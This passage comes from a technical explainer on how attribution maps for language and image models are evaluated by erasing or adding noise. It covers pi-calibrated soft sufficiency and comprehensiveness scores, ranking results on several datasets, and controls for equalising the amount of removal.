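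This makes some published comparisons hard to interpret. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) adds Soft-NC and Soft-NS, divides the total by a random map's total, and takes the logarithm. On a set of factual prompts, its method averaged 1.81 across six language models, and the next best averaged 0.59. If the method's maps had higher attribution scores on average than the others, some of that lead could come from removing more of the text for Soft-NC and keeping more of it for Soft-NS.

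### Calibrating the amount

Huang and Chan solve this by adjusting every map to keep the same expected share of tokens, π. They raise each score to a power α, chosen separately for each map and text so that the adjusted scores average π. For example, before adjustment, a map with scores (0.8, 0.6) keeps 70% of a two-token text on average, and one with scores (0.36, 0.16) keeps 26%. With π = 0.5, α = 2 changes the first map's scores to (0.64, 0.36) and α = 0.5 changes the second's to (0.6, 0.4), so both keep 50%. The calibrated metrics, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, use these adjusted scores. Huang and Chan test π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

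Calibration changed the rankings considerably. On IMDB, random scores fell from second place on soft sufficiency to last with both Llama and Mistral-7B. Value Zeroing, which had been last before calibration, ranked first with one model and second with the other. Averaged over five datasets, Grad-ELLM ranked seventh of nine maps on π-Soft-NS with both models.

Grad-ELLM had the best average π-Soft-NC with both models, but with one of them this depended on a single dataset, BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions. Grad-ELLM scored 2.398 on BoolQ, while no method scored above 0.82 on any of the other four datasets. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would have ranked fourth.

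Even with equal amounts of erasure, real maps do not always beat random ones. With one model on SST2, another set of film reviews, random scores had the best π-Soft-NC of all nine maps. Huang and Chan note that most methods beat random scores only when π is above about 0.5. They are unsure whether the model needs more context to do the task or the maps put the top tokens in the wrong order.

The calibration also has drawbacks. It changes the proportions between scores, which soft erasure was meant to take into account. Maps with scores (0.8, 0.6) and (0.64, 0.36) become identical, because squaring the first gives the second. A score of zero stays at zero for any positive α, so a map with zeros for 80% of its tokens can never keep more than 20%.

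Huang and Chan's version is also less gradual than Zhao and Aletras's. It draws one random number for each token, so each draw either leaves a token intact or erases it entirely. Only the average over repeated draws, 15 for each text and value of π, varies smoothly with the scores.

### Equal amounts of removal in images

Whole-pixel erasure at 25% removes a quarter of the pixels for every attribution map, so the amount erased is always the same. In text, hard erasure can remove different numbers of tokens when explanations differ in size. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) compares explanations that mark single tokens with others that mark longer spans, and adjusts the selections so that every explanation and a random baseline change the same number of tokens.

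Gradual image tests lack this automatic control, so a worse map can rank higher just because its scores are larger. In the earlier two-pixel example, adding noise with variance 10 times the score reduced accuracy to 70.6% with the map (1, 2) and to 74.6% with the worse map (2, 1). Doubling the worse map's scores to (4, 2) would reduce accuracy to 68.1% and put that map ahead, even though the ratio between its scores would be the same.

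GOAR avoids the simplest form of this problem. Park and colleagues plot performance against the length of the shift, so a method cannot gain an advantage at a given length merely by producing larger scores. But denoising can shorten one map's shift more than another's. Researchers could check for this by measuring how far the images have moved after denoising.

Comparisons between maps should equalise the noise added or the length of the shift, not the class information lost, because that loss is what the benchmark is meant to measure. A useful control is a map that spreads the same total evenly over all the pixels. In the two-pixel example, with a total noise variance of 30, even noise gives 71.6% accuracy. The map (1, 2) beats this control by only one percentage point, and the map (2, 1) does worse by three.
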